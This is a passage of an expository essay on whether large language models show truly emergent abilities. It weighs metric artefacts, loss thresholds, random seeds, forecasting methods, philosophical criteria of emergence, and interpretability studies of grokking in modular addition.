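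### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers were four or five digits long, the share of exactly right answers jumped with model size. On the same answers, the token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to change, add or delete to correct an answer, fell smoothly as size increased. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

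These results support the explanation, but four models are very few, and none of them lies between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent give a score of 4, while 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 percent give 49. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list, more than 92 percent of emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use those two metrics, because 92 percent would be unremarkable if 90 percent of tasks used them.

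In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to show emergent abilities and rescored them with a different metric, the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal probabilities, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

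They also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when scored on getting three right in a row.

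The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but not that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They also warn that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

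Exact match is often the right metric, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A person who needs correct sums would have found GPT-3 useless at 6.7 billion parameters and fairly useful at 175 billion. That difference is real, but the objection shows that someone who tracked the probability of each token might have predicted it. Whether the ability counts as emergent therefore depends on which quantity one extrapolates.

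### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. One reason was that size is a poor guide to ability across model families. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, after training on more and better-filtered text. Du and colleagues trained three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on less text.

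Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold was about the same for all four, although they differed in language and answer format.

To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which has no built-in threshold. This probability also began to improve only at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, however, fell even before that point. Du and colleagues reply that a lower Brier score does not always mean that a model is better at the task. Suppose that there are four options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.25. If it puts the remaining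 0.75 on a single wrong option, its Brier score is 1.125. If it spreads the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options, its score is 0.75, although it is no more likely to choose correctly. This weakens the LaMDA test for tasks with more than two options, since the Brier score can improve smoothly while the probability of the right option stays flat.

This is the best evidence that some thresholds are not produced by the metric. But at the threshold the slope changes and scores then climb gradually, rather than jumping from failure to success. The threshold loss of 2.2 is also not universal, because loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, and Du and colleagues kept both the same for all their models.

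"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition accounts for small models that outperform larger ones, but it doesn't specify how many points above chance a model must score for the ability to count as present.

### The same model trained many times

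Developers usually train a large model once at each size, so a scaling curve connects single runs. A run's random starting parameters depend on a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what the curve would look like if developers trained each model hundreds of times with different seeds.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results split into two groups. Some runs had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

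An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent, a failed run scores 5 percent, and the chance of success rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five model sizes. The average score then rises evenly, from 13.5 to 30.5, 47.5, 64.5 and 81.5 percent. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5 or 90. The most likely pattern is a jump somewhere in the middle, and its position depends partly on luck. On another task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found a sudden jump with one seed and a nearly straight line with another, using the same data and settings.

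The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst token in each answer, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. But the result also counts against the idea that an ability appears at a particular size. The two groups first appeared at three layers when they varied the network's depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied its width. This change was abrupt and came at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. A minimum size therefore exists, but an estimate from one run at each size will usually be too high.

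Repeating this with a large language model would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead replaced part of the last layers of models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with random values and continued training with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the training data, nearly all copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero. When they made up 10 percent, the copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25 percent or above. When they made up more than 20 percent, all copies scored about 25 percent or more. The copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters did not split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the data.

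Since guessing among four options gives 25 percent, a score near zero means the model was not answering with one of the letters. The split therefore mostly reflects learning the exam's format, along with some recovered knowledge. This fits the suspicion that many of the MMLU topics on Wei's list have one cause. The split is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, and copies of one trained model are not independent training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) partly addresses the lack of independent runs with Pythia, a family of language models trained from scratch, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities also appeared sharply and at random during training in these models.

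### Easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat because two trends cancel out. Tung-Yu Wu and Pei-Yu Lo sorted benchmark questions by difficulty in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions it first rose, then fell, and then rose steadily. Berti and colleagues describe the flat stretch that results as a statistical illusion of stagnation. The following invented scores have the same shape:

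| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Hard questions | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The average shows no change until the last model, although the scores on both halves change at every step. Wu and Lo found that the overall score begins to climb roughly where scores on the easy questions start to rise for the second time. They used this to predict jumps by extrapolating the trends for easy and hard questions separately.

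The finding explains why an average can be flat, but not why larger models should get worse at anything. On hard questions, a slightly better model may choose a plausible wrong answer, whereas a worse one guesses at random. Unlike the metric objection, this explanation does not require the underlying improvement to be smooth. A jump in the average could come from real reversals in how models answer particular questions.

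### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Most of the tasks on Wei's list came with solved examples in the prompt, so a high score may reflect a general ability to learn from such examples, called in-context learning, instead of a separate ability for each task. Sheng Lu and colleagues made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024). They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models of up to 175 billion parameters. They tested models with and without examples in the prompt, and compared models trained to follow instructions with models that were not. They concluded that in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language, accounts for the supposed emergent abilities. They argued that training models to follow instructions mostly gives the models another way to use in-context learning.

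In the original GPT-3 results, in-context learning explains much of the ability to add three-digit numbers, but not all of it. The largest model got 80.4 percent of the sums right with 50 examples in the prompt and 34.2 percent with none, so the examples account for more than half of its score. But the score without examples also jumped, from 1.4 percent at 13 billion parameters, even though OpenAI had not trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Memorization is unlikely to explain that score, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 test sums and found only 17 of them.

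If dozens of abilities depend on learning from examples, a list of 137 abilities overstates the number of separate changes. But that would not explain why the smaller models learned so little from the same 50 examples.

### Predicting jumps in advance

If an ability is emergent because nobody can extrapolate it from smaller models, a good forecast would show that it was not emergent. Researchers have tried several ways to make such a forecast.

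In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Shengding Hu and colleagues introduced PASSUNTIL, a method for measuring very low success rates. A small model attempts a problem until it succeeds. If this takes 20,000 attempts, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they extrapolated from such rates to predict how well it would write code, and were off by only 0.05 percent. But even with these finer measurements, success on some tasks grew faster than the usual scaling formula allows.

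Other researchers predict in two steps, first the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss. Yangyi Chen and colleagues used models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion, with errors of about 5 and 10 percent. Predicting the loss is easy, but predicting the score is difficult if the task has a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found and the losses of all available models are still above it. The scores of those models barely change as the loss falls, so they don't show how much the score will improve below the threshold.

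Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, makes the jump occur in smaller models, and using more examples moves it further. Researchers can therefore measure where the jump occurs with several amounts of fine-tuning and extrapolate back to none. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, this sometimes correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. The two largest versions of GPT-3 were nearly fourteen-fold apart in compute, so a forecast from the smaller one would not have extended to the larger.

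Schaeffer and other colleagues described a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests in 2024. A model passes a question if it gives the right option more probability than each wrong one. Suppose that the right option's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while a wrong option's rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model now chooses the wrong option, even though it has become better at predicting the right one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA, whose average log-probabilities for right and wrong answers moved together among smaller models and separated only at the size where scores began to rise sharply.

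Results from 2026 are better, but much of the progress is on easier questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work in which small models, using 0.01 percent of the final compute, made several well-known benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable. That figure measures how often the better of two training datasets was correctly chosen, where chance is 50 percent, and not how well researchers can predict when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses this second question more directly. It argues that researchers can forecast emergence for an individual seed, with a range of uncertainty, and describes a blind test with criteria fixed beforehand.

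Developers can thus predict a larger model's loss well, and often its score on a benchmark where smaller models already do better than chance. When every existing model still scores at chance, forecasts sometimes work over a modest increase in compute. If Zhao and colleagues are right about random seeds, the best possible forecast for such an ability may be the probability that a larger model will have it.

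### Which of the five claims a scaling curve can test

Scaling curves can test whether a change is abrupt, but only after the researcher has decided what is changing, how to score it and whether to plot one run or many. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the most common result changed abruptly, but the share of successful runs for the same networks did not.

The curves can also test one kind of unpredictability, the failure of extrapolation from smaller models. Havlík reads the metric objection as aimed at this kind. If people called an ability emergent because it was unpredictable, and another metric makes it predictable, they no longer have that reason to call it emergent. But the curves contain no information about a network's parts, so they cannot test whether an ability is unpredictable from those parts, which is what Lewes and Broad meant.

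Novelty is testable only in the weak sense that smaller models lack an ability that larger ones have, and whether a model counts as lacking it depends on the cutoff chosen. The smallest version of GPT-3 got three of the 2,000 sums right. This could be described as a very poor ability to add or as no ability at all, and the scores are not enough to determine which description is better.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. This is a claim about non-additivity, which his experiments did not test. They compared whole models with each other and did not measure what any part of a network contributes. The formula p^L combines contributions from the tokens of an answer rather than the parts of the network.

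The result by Du and colleagues comes closest to a higher-level law. Once they knew a model's loss, knowing its size gave them almost no further information about its scores, which resembles the way Tc and T screen off the layout of the spins in a magnet. But the loss is itself a score, an average over the model's guesses about text, so the finding connects one kind of performance with another and doesn't describe how the network produces either. For example, a program that looks up three-digit sums in a table of a million answers and one that carries digits from column to column would both score 100 percent, so no test score for those sums could distinguish them.

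## The argument for requiring a simpler description of the network

The table of a million sums is far larger than a program that adds by carrying digits. The program needs only the result for each pair of digits, with or without a carry from the previous column. Those 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries are enough to add numbers of any length. Krakauer and colleagues think a difference of this kind inside the network should decide whether an ability counts as emergent.

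By their criterion, a system shows emergence when it reorganizes so that a new, usually shorter description predicts its behaviour, and the details of its parts add nothing to the prediction. The change need not be abrupt or surprising. They value emergence because it saves effort. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can predict recessions, though imperfectly, from stock prices, unemployment and interest rates without tracking every person.

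A jump in performance is therefore not enough to show emergence. A program may fail until somebody adds its last missing loop and then work perfectly, and Krakauer and colleagues don't count that as emergence. They also don't count double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because fitting straight lines and simple curves to data can produce the same pattern.

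### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and write that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same sort produces a new organization with a short description. Enough molecules together make a fluid, which a few bulk quantities describe.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly as a control variable changes, and the new state has a new description. Iron becomes magnetic as it cools, for example, and its magnetization then describes it.
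- **Compression:** the system itself uses a condensed representation to work better. The human eye has roughly 100 million light receptors but sends its signals to the brain along only about a million nerve fibres.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of building blocks that it can combine to encode many inputs. Some cells in the visual system respond to a bright spot with a dark surround, or the reverse, and many such responses together can encode an image.
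- **Generalization:** what the system acquires for one task helps it with another. Groups of neurons in the brain form maps of space, and the brain also uses these maps for information that isn't spatial.

The list is looser than the criterion because the fifth condition does not require a shorter description. Someone who learns to ride a motorcycle quickly after years of cycling meets that condition, whatever has happened in their brain. It makes more sense to treat the shorter description as the requirement and the five conditions as kinds of evidence for it. Krakauer and colleagues support this reading when they call a predictive, compressed description the "minimum and necessary" sign of emergence.

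The criterion must also require the description to include variables inside the program, such as the carry, that help produce the answer. Otherwise, "it gives the sum of the two numbers" would meet the criterion for any perfect adding program. That short description predicts the answers without mentioning the program's parts, and it works equally well whether the program uses a table of a million answers or the carrying method. Krakauer and colleagues set this requirement for language models, asking for coarse-grained variables that form "effective mechanisms" within the network and make its individual weights irrelevant to prediction.

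### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage across it. This property comes from how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed quartz to have it. Krakauer and colleagues call this knowledge-out emergence, in which many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. Anderson's crystals are also an example of it.

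In knowledge-in emergence, the parts have taken in structured information from a complex environment, through evolution, learning or training. Bodily organs, stock indices and the abilities of language models are of this kind. Each part may have been adjusted individually, so less of the order comes free. Krakauer and colleagues give five examples:

| Phenomenon | What the parts do | What the whole does |
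|---|---|---|
| Insect trails | Each insect leaves a chemical trace that prompts others to act | The colony finds and gathers resources efficiently |
| Turing patterns | Substances that activate or inhibit each other spread at different speeds | Stripes, segments or spirals form |
| Flocking | Each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close | The flock avoids obstacles together |
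| Visual receptive fields | Cells pass on as much information as possible | Filters for spots and their surrounds form |
| Content-addressable memory | Units with thresholds update at different times | The network corrects errors and generalizes |

They write that establishing emergence in any of these cases requires identifying what the parts do as well as how the whole behaves.

Content-addressable memory belongs in this table if it means the stored patterns, which somebody put into the connections of Hopfield's network. But nobody put in the network's meaningless stable states or its limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit. With random connections, Hopfield's network also settled into a few outcomes without storing anything. One network can thus have both kinds of emergent property. Turing patterns also fit awkwardly, because chemists have produced them in gels without living cells. The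 distinction works better for single properties than for whole systems.

It does help explain why a scaling curve is a poor match for a phase transition. Temperature is one number, whereas the scale of a language model covers billions of interdependent parameters and a huge body of text. In Hopfield's network, the number of patterns per unit could serve as a single control parameter because the patterns were random. Human writing isn't random, so a network can learn very different things from two texts of equal length.

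### Does training rule out emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues observe that every engineered system screens off irrelevant detail, but people rarely call such systems emergent, because somebody designed them to behave as they do. Likewise, if extensive training "programs" a property into a network, they would hardly call that property emergent. They also think that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker claims of emergence become. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal counterpart for every external detail and would need no summary.

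Havlík takes the opposite view. A network's ability to recognise cats is spread across its weights rather than held in any one neuron or layer, so he regards it as an emergent property of the whole. He also argues that there is no analytical way to derive a model's abilities from the behaviour of single neurons, or that behaviour from the abilities. He compares networks to cellular automata such as the Game of Life and borrows Bedau's condition that only a simulation can reveal the outcome. Developers therefore have to train a network to find out what it will be able to do.

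Havlík has a good argument against defining emergence by scale. If people had only ever built large models, they would have no smaller ones to compare them with, but the large models would have the same abilities for the same reasons. His argument from the spread of an ability over the weights is weaker. It would also apply to a network that spread a million memorized sums over its weights, and to the mass of a bronze statue, which no single part of the statue has. The derivation may be missing only because nobody has found one yet.

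Training sets a goal without specifying a mechanism. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the next token, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. If the training text contains sums, training rewards correct sums, which makes addition a target in a way that the voltage of quartz never was. But training doesn't specify whether the network should carry digits or memorize answers. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes a field that seeks out useful behaviours in trained models but lacks explanations of them. One would expect this if developers choose the goal and leave the method open.

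A good score is therefore poor evidence of emergence, because training optimizes for the score, but training doesn't prevent emergence. Krakauer and colleagues accept this, writing that knowledge-in systems can still have global properties that screen off detail, and their table consists of such systems. But a mechanism that nobody planned may also be sprawling, so the lack of a plan doesn't establish emergence either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think that training can produce compact mechanisms. Some networks memorize their examples and only much later begin to handle new ones, and measures of their internal complexity typically fall when this happens.

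### Where the two sides disagree

Carroll and Parola classify emergence by how a theory of the whole relates to a theory of the parts. In their first three types, coarse-graining a state before it changes gives the same result as coarse-graining it afterward.

- **Type 0** requires only this condition, and the small-scale theory need not divide the system into parts.
- **Type 1** adds that each thing in the large-scale theory consists of particular neighbouring parts. In Type 1a, a short formula translates from the parts to the whole, as when one calculates the density of a fluid from its particles. In Type 1b, the translation is hardly shorter than a list of cases. Defining a glider in the Game of Life, for instance, more or less means listing its cells.
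- **Type 2** allows large-scale things that depend on widely scattered parts, as a mental state may depend on neurons all over the brain.
- **Type 3** adds large-scale variables that the parts do not determine. This is close to strong emergence.

Type 3 does not apply to a language model on an ordinary computer, for the same reason that its output can't be strongly emergent. An ability that depends on neurons throughout the network could be Type 2.

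The classification separates the length of the law for the whole from the length of the translation from the parts to the whole. If a network adds by carrying digits but represents the carry through an untidy pattern of activity in thousands of neurons, the law is short and the translation is long. Krakauer and colleagues should call this ability emergent because it has a compact mechanism, and Havlík would call it emergent because nobody could infer it from single neurons.

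Havlík and Krakauer and colleagues disagree about a network that stores a million sums separately. Havlík's reasons for calling an ability emergent still apply, since the ability belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron. But the network fails Krakauer and colleagues' test, because it has no intermediate variables between the question and the answer.

The two sides also set nearly opposite conditions for emergence. Bedau's condition, which Havlík adapts, rules out any short cut to predicting the outcome. Krakauer and colleagues require an effective theory, which is such a short cut. The mean-field magnet therefore meets their condition but not Bedau's. A language model could still meet both if Bedau's condition applies to training and the other to the finished network. It may be that the only way to find out which abilities training will produce is to train the model, and that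 the finished network still has a short description.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues do not think an emergent capability makes a language model intelligent. Calculators have many efficient routines but can't draw analogies between them or adapt one for a new purpose. They use "emergent intelligence" to mean solving a wide range of problems with a few coarse-grained ideas, which they sum up as "less is more". Their example is the inverse-square law, under which doubling the distance from a source reduces its effect to a quarter. The law applies to gravity, electric charge and sound.

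Krakauer and colleagues also stress that people can pass on such ideas with little effort. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error. In both species, activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, took on a structure that let them infer which set of pairings applied. Verbal instruction gave humans the same structure within minutes. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. Models can perform new tasks from instructions in a prompt, but that alone doesn't show whether their internal activity reorganizes in a comparable way.

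In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replied that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He cites a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in which participants read about a general who splits up his army so that it can converge on a fortress along several mined roads. Gick and Holyoak then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant.

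Human experts are often no more flexible. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less easily than novices. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large stock of specialized responses. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count as intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", a machine made up of millions of narrow modules.

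But the tumour study also supports Krakauer and colleagues. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76 percent in another gave complete or partial solutions. People seldom noticed the analogy by themselves, but a few words were enough to make an old idea useful for a new problem. Krakauer and colleagues have this kind of low-effort transfer in mind.

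Kilov suggests that scientists who repeatedly find unifying principles may just be lucky. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point because luck produces even more apparent experts than he supposed. But the comparison shows only that luck could explain repeated success. Kilov accepts the inverse-square law as a real example of emergent intelligence, so he mainly disagrees about whether anything less should be called intelligence. He also describes language models as collections of specialized patterns, but his evidence comes from studies of people.

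Other writers also disagree about the word "intelligence". In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". Chen, Belkin and colleagues take the opposing side in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) and call the evidence clear. Neither position determines whether a network has a compact internal description.

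### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues doubted that the abilities of language models were general. Several supposedly emergent abilities had failed when researchers varied the questions, and memorization was hard to rule out without access to the training text. Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse.

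The results of the following autumn are strong evidence on the other side. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

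A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. One model has solved hundreds of such problems, so its mathematical ability is unlikely to consist of tricks for familiar test questions. The doubts of 2025 are now much weaker for mathematics. They may still hold for other kinds of task, where irrelevant details could mislead even a model that proves new theorems.

Mitchell had already said why such successes are hard to interpret. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded in July, she discussed an AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution combined two parts of mathematics in a new way, and she called such combinations creative. But she said she did not know how to talk about transfer to a new area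 "when something's been trained on everything".

The proofs also don't show whether the model's internal description is compact. The model might have a few powerful ideas that it adapts to many problems, or it might have thousands of separate techniques and try combinations until one works. Either could produce a short, elegant proof. The cost of finding a proof matters for "less is more", which requires economy of effort, but it doesn't show which kind of description the model has. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the cost of solving some long-open problems at a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens. He regards human understanding as the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as a residue. This resembles the distinction between capability and intelligence, but it concerns the purpose of mathematics, not how a network finds a proof.

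*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* calls these mathematical abilities emergent because nobody explicitly designed or planned them. Krakauer and colleagues would want to test a different claim. Mitchell came closer to that claim in the July interview, where she said that emergent computations in AI systems are "not easy to find, but they're there". She hoped that researchers would find them by studying the weights and activity inside the models. Her statement was more confident than the 2025 paper, which called the evidence incomplete.

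### What to look for inside a network

Conceptual argument can establish what to look for in such a search. For example, a network might add 478 and 356 and get 834. The units digits, 8 and 6, add up to 14, so there is a carry of 1 into the tens column. If the network uses a carry, researchers should be able to find the activity that represents it and replace it with the corresponding activity from another sum. A replacement from 479 + 358, which also has a carry from the units, should leave the answer unchanged. A replacement from 471 + 352, which has no carry from the units, should change the answer to 824. If this works for many sums, then once the carry is known, the particular units digits don't help predict the tens digit.

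Carroll and Parola require the translation from parts to whole to stay the same over time, because otherwise researchers could always adjust it to fit. The layers of a transformer have different weights, so each layer may need its own translation. With enough freedom in choosing these translations, researchers could make almost any account of the network's behavior fit. They can guard against this by choosing the translations using some examples, then testing them unchanged on others.

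Argument alone cannot say whether a given network will pass. Nor does it say how to measure compactness, though Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, made an attempt that cites the work of Krakauer and colleagues. They used a small network with 500 fixed, randomly connected units that feed a trained layer of ten, and trained it to predict the next step of chaotic systems. Their first measure is, apart from a correction for information that pairs of units share,

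Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V next).

Here V is the learned representation, Xᵢ is the activity of unit i, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ψ rises when the representation predicts its own future better relative to how well the individual units predict it. A second measure, Λ, is 1 when the representation has no detectable trace of the underlying network's settings, much as magnets with different arrangements of spins can have the same Tc.

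Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise occurring within about 8 rounds of training. Ψ first fell, then recovered, and took about 40 rounds to reach half of its recovery. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the targets to remove any real pattern over time, Λ still rose to about 0.85, but Ψ did not recover. In this network, independence from the underlying details (Λ) developed first and partly without the task, while the self-predicting representation (Ψ) required learning the task.

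A positive Ψ would have been sufficient for emergence by their measure, but Ψ stayed negative throughout, partly because the sum can count the same piece of information up to 500 times if 500 units carry it. Rajpal and Goodman therefore interpret only the changes in Ψ. A rise in Ψ doesn't show what the representation stands for or whether the network's answers depend on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the answers.

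## Experiments on what changes inside a network

To find out whether a network adds by carrying digits or by looking up stored answers, researchers have to examine the network itself. Berti and colleagues suggest three questions to ask about any ability:

- Does a simple internal mechanism track the ability?
- Does altering the mechanism change the behaviour?
- Does the mechanism screen off the weights, so that someone who knows its state can predict the behaviour without knowing the rest of the network?

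A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. Something inside a network can track an ability without causing it. Disabling a part of the network can also remove an ability even when that part's state can't be used to predict what the network will do. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

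### Addition on a circle

The clearest answers come from a very small network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This works like adding hours on a clock, but the numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained repeatedly on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

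The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the number a sits at ka/113 of a full turn. If k is 14, then 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn, once whole turns are dropped, and 50 sits at 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is exactly where 37 sits. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

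cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

which is highest when c is the right answer.

With one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the next-best answer 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so the mechanism occupies ten directions in the activity of 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activity along those directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. The ability therefore depends on the mechanism, and the rest of the activity adds nothing useful to the prediction. This is about as close to screening off as one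 could expect in a trained network.

The mechanism also developed much more gradually than the scores improved. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized its training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the mechanism grew steadily while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Performance on those sums jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorization, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, their networks did not grok.

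Nobody could have used this gradual growth to forecast the jump, though, because measuring the growth requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers use far fewer frequencies than one-layer networks without attention, and that changing the training settings can lead to different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies arise by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which lucky starting values give some parts of a network an advantage. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*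 (2024), the measure of progress that works well for modular addition differs from the one that works for multiplication. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking becomes weaker as the number of inputs to add rises from two to five.

### Does grokking sharpen with size?

Many researchers call grokking a phase transition. Only an infinite system can have a perfectly sharp transition, so physicists check whether a change sharpens as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to grokking on modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026).

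Their control parameter was the share of all possible sums used for training. Their order parameter measured how strongly a network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. They calculated it as the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others. If the five directions carry half of the variance, the result is 0, and if they carry 90 percent, it is about 2.2. They used the modulus, which was 113 in the earlier experiment, as the size of the system.

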